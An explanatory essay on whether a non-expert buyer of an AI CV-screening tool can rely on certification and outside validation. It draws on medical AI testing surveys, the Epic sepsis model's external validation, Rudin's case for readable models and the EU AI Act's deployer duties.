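The recruitment firm's director takes painkillers and uses a kettle without inspecting either. Other people have tested them, and she would learn little by repeating their work. If she can rely on such testing for medicine, it is reasonable to ask why she should inspect a CV-screening tool herself.

### The case for relying on validation

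This argument is most developed in medicine. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that patients who take them do better. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a similar case for medical AI, arguing that current explanation methods can't reliably show whether a single output is right and that thorough validation on many patients protects people better. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, from the same year, also warns against requiring explanations of black-box models, and notes that many of the AI devices American regulators had cleared by then used models that nobody can read. Regulators therefore already accept test results in place of a readable model.

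The argument applies even more strongly to people without expertise. A doctor may notice that an explanation makes no medical sense, but the director has no such knowledge of machine learning. A specialist who tests the CV tool on 3,000 applications will learn more about it than the director could from reading explanations. If 500 firms buy the same tool, it would be wasteful for each to test whether it can read a PDF.

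The comparison with drugs is weak because drug trials measure whether patients get better, and AI products rarely face anything as demanding. We Count's *What's Wrong with “Explainable A.I.”*, a summary of a Fortune article, makes this point about deep learning in healthcare. A certificate for a supplier's management system is also no substitute for a trial.

The other weakness is that doctors do make their own checks when they prescribe an approved drug. They ask about allergies and other medicines, adjust the dose and see the patient again. The regulator can't make these checks because they depend on the patient. A kettle doesn't need them, since water boils in much the same way in every kitchen and the owner notices when it doesn't. The CV tool is more like the drug, because its results depend on who applies and the firm rarely finds out which rejected candidates were good.

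### The case for models people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also has a low opinion of explanations, but she concludes instead that for decisions with serious consequences, developers should build models that people can read directly.

Her main example is COMPAS, the American courts' reoffending tool, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. Rudin compares it with a model that a computer learned from data and that fits into three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

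- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- of any age with more than three previous offences.

On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar error rates.

A short model also leaves less room for mistakes in the input. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%$$

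With three entries it is about 3%. Certifying the model wouldn't prevent these mistakes, because they happen in the office of whoever uses it.

Rudin disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. In her work predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods she compared differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Readable results helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing them improved the predictions much more than changing the method did. Her claim is strongest for data that already consist of meaningful categories, such as age or number of arrests. A CV is free text, so a tool may need a complex model to extract the facts, but it could then score them with a short points table. A recruiter could check both the facts and the points.

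This would let the director do part of the inspection herself. Anyone who reads the three rules can see that one applies only to men, and can object. They can also see that the rules ignore how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores it too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. But the director would still need someone to test whether high scorers do well in the job.

Rudin proposes banning black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version of her proposal would only require companies to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. That figure would be useful on a certificate. If the supplier's model were right 82% of the time and a points table 81%, the director could ask why she should accept a tool that nobody can read for one more percentage point of accuracy.

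### How many hospitals test what they use

Whether buyers check AI for themselves is best documented for American hospitals. Many of them use models that predict, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate, and most get at least some of these from the company that supplies their electronic patient records. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report how many hospitals had checked all or most of their models on data from their own hospital or hospital group:

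| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Testing had increased overall since 2023, when the figures were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. But *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that almost a third of the hospitals using predictive models in 2024 did none of the three checks for most of their models.

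These figures probably overstate how well the hospitals test their models. The hospitals reported them themselves, and a "test" could be anything from a careful study to a quick look at some results. A hospital could also count a test on patients elsewhere in its group. The survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology, yet 21% of respondents didn't know whether anybody had tested the models for bias.

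Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to test their models in 2023, according to the University of Minnesota, as were hospitals that built their own models. In Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, the researchers explain that building and testing a model take similar skills, so the hospitals that rely most on a supplier's claims are often the least able to check them.

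Even well-resourced buyers often lack the tools for technical inspection. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, describes a survey of 27 health systems in which 92% tested AI before introducing it, but only 44% had a separate data environment for testing. Seventeen respondents complained of relying on manual spreadsheets.

Hospitals have also been buying other kinds of AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share a year earlier. They most commonly use it to write notes from recorded consultations. Of the hospitals using generative AI, 85% got at least some of it from outside developers other than their records supplier. Methods for checking these tools are less mature, as Everson and colleagues point out, so hospitals may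 have tested a smaller share of the AI they use today than the table suggests.

The government-owned hospitals give some idea of how public bodies manage. There is much less evidence on small private firms, and the ICO's findings on recruitment came only from employers who volunteered. A recruitment firm without technical staff is more like an independent hospital than a large group, and it probably tests even less than the hospital does, because hospitals employ clinicians and have an IT department.

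### A sepsis model in two versions

A well-known failure of a purchased model involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading supplier of hospital records software, released a model that alerted staff to patients likely to develop sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers judge such models by the *AUROC*, the chance that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 University of Michigan study, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found 0.63. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model caught only a third of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false.

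In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. He considered that definition imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients. A certifier who checked Epic's calculation but not its definition of sepsis would have missed this problem and certified the figure.

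Other hospitals had similar results. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. None of the 11 sites reached the bottom of Epic's range. But Epic's model for predicting which patients will deteriorate did almost as well in outside tests (0.79) as in Epic's own (0.80). A hospital couldn't have told from Epic's documentation which figure to believe.

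Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
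| Alert score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right or too low. But the second row shows why a hospital still has to do its own tests. If Michigan had used Emory's alert score of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row depends on how hospitals organise their work. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before they had one. At a hospital with a slow laboratory, the model may be unreliable for many of the patients who need it.

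The two versions support different sides of the argument. The first version did badly at so many hospitals that a competent certifier testing it at several would probably have noticed. Central testing would have protected far more patients than asking every hospital to repeat the Michigan study, which most could not have done. Central testing could also confirm that the second version generally works, but it could not determine which alert score a particular hospital should use.

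Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many nurses are on the ward.

A good result for one version is also of little use to a hospital running another. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version of the sepsis model, almost three years after the second came out.

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) uses the original sepsis model to argue that healthcare AI should always be evaluated in the setting where people will use it. Local evaluation makes sense for alert scores and staffing. Requiring it for everything would make small hospitals repeat work that others can do better, and the survey figures suggest that many of them wouldn't do it.

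### What the law leaves to the deployer

The EU's AI Act also divides the work. The provider has to show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, while Article 26 gives separate duties to the deployer. For recruitment tools these apply from December 2027. The recruitment firm will have to

- use the tool according to the provider's instructions,
- put people with the necessary competence, training and authority in charge of overseeing it,
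- make sure that any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose,
- monitor the tool, and if it may pose a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities,
- keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them, and
- tell applicants that it is using the tool on them.

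A provider's certificate or CE mark doesn't relieve the firm of any of these duties. If the firm uses a tool certified for office jobs to choose warehouse staff, it breaks the first rule on the list, even though the certificate is still valid. If recruiters notice in March that the tool rejects everyone with a foreign degree and keep using it until June, the firm can't defend itself by producing a certificate from January.

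The firm could pay a consultant to review the logs each month and the supplier to train the recruiters. But the duty to have a competent person in charge is hard to outsource, because that person needs the authority to overrule the tool on an ordinary working day.

Most of the firm's duties under Article 26 concern things that only the firm can see or decide, which is a sensible way to treat a buyer without expertise. The firm doesn't have to understand the model's calculations or repeat the provider's tests. Monitoring is the weak point, because the firm may not notice a problem that it should report.

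### Which checks can somebody else do?

"Inspection" covers many different tasks. An outsider can do those whose results are the same for every buyer. The more a result depends on the firm's applicants, recruiters or rules, the more of the work stays with the firm:

| Task | Can somebody else do it? | What the firm still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the program keeps to its method's guarantees | Yes | Nothing |
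| Test whether small changes to a CV alter the score | Yes | Mention any unusual CV formats it receives |
| Measure running time and energy use | Mostly | Estimate how many CVs it will process |
| Check that the documentation is complete and correct | Yes | Read the conditions of use and follow them |
| Measure accuracy and differences between groups | Partly | Compare the people tested with its own applicants |
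| Choose the cut-off score | Partly | Decide how many interviews it can afford and how many good candidates it is willing to miss |
| Fit the tool into recruiters' work | No | Decide who may overrule a score and how much time they get |
| Monitor the tool in use | Partly | Notice odd results and report them |
| Give applicants reasons | Partly | Explain its own decision and correct mistakes |

The care label that Morik and colleagues designed mainly covers the tasks in the first and third rows. Relying on experts for those tasks is clearly better than asking the director to do them.

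A buyer can most easily go wrong with the items in the middle of the table, because the certifier has done part of the work and the buyer may assume it is complete. For example, an accuracy figure of 94% may not hold for the firm's own mix of applicants, which the certifier doesn't know.

The last row is partly a legal matter because Article 86 of the AI Act can require the deployer to explain its decision. The supplier can provide the recorded facts and the main influences on the score, but it can't explain why a recruiter followed a score of 54 after the applicant told her about parental leave.

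### A trial that needs only counting

Some of the firm's own tasks sound technical, but a non-expert can do a useful version of them. Suppose the director runs the tool silently for a month, which means that it scores every application but the recruiters don't see the scores. They read 200 CVs in the usual way and choose 60 people they would like to interview. She then compares their choices with the tool's:

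| | Cut-off of 60 | Cut-off of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' 60 choices that the tool also shortlists | 48 | 54 |
| Other applicants whom the tool shortlists | 27 | 45 |
| Total interviews | 75 | 99 |

Lowering the cut-off would add 24 interviews and find six more of the people the recruiters wanted. The director is better qualified than any certifier to decide whether that is worth it, because it is a business decision. She should also read the CVs of the 12 people the tool missed at a cut-off of 60. If nine of them are career changers, she has found a problem that she could easily have missed by looking only at the overall accuracy figure.

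The trial has limits. The recruiters may be wrong about who deserves an interview, and if they share the tool's biases, the comparison will make both look good. The sample is also small. The tool missed 20% of the recruiters' choices, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from 12% to 32%. Two hundred applicants are too few to compare most ethnic groups or find rare faults, so the firm has to rely on the certifier's larger tests for those.

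Once the tool is in use, the firm stops learning about the people the tool rejects. It can fix this by interviewing a small random sample of them, without telling the interviewer which candidates the tool rejected. Suppose the tool rejects 1,000 people in a year, the firm interviews 50 of them, and five turn out to be as good as the people it normally hires. That suggests the tool turns away about 100 good candidates a year, though the true number could be from roughly 40 to 210. Fifty extra interviews are a real expense for a small firm, but without a check like this it can hardly tell how many good applicants the tool rejects.

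Small firms could also share the work. In the American survey, hospitals that belonged to a group were almost twice as likely as independent ones to have tested most of their models for accuracy. Part of the reason may be that groups are richer, but they can also employ one team to test models for all their members. A trade association could do the same for recruitment firms, as long as it reported each firm's results separately, because an average could hide the differences between them.

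### Questions to ask about a certificate

Before any trial, the director can find out what the supplier's certificate is worth to her by asking five questions. None of them requires technical knowledge, and a supplier with a good certificate should be able to answer them in an email:

| Question | A useful answer | An answer that should worry her |
|---|---|---|
| What did the certifier examine? | "The whole screening tool, including the program that reads the files" | "Our AI management system" |
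| Which version did they examine? | "Version 4.2, which is the one you would get" | "The certificate covers the product in general" |
| Whose data did they use? | "8,000 applicants for office jobs, with separate results for career changers" | "Our own benchmark data" |
| Who did the work, and who paid? | "An accredited laboratory ran the tests. We paid, and here is the full report" | "An independent expert reviewed our documents" |
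| Until when is it valid? | "Until January 2028, or until we change the model" | "It has no expiry date" |

A worrying answer means that there may have been no independent test of the tool the director is about to buy, though it doesn't prove that the tool is bad. She should either ask for a test or give the tool less power, for instance by letting it suggest which CVs to read first while recruiters still read all of them.

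She should also put the useful answers into the contract. If the supplier has to announce every model change two weeks in advance, she can run the 200 applications from her trial through the new version and see whose result changes.
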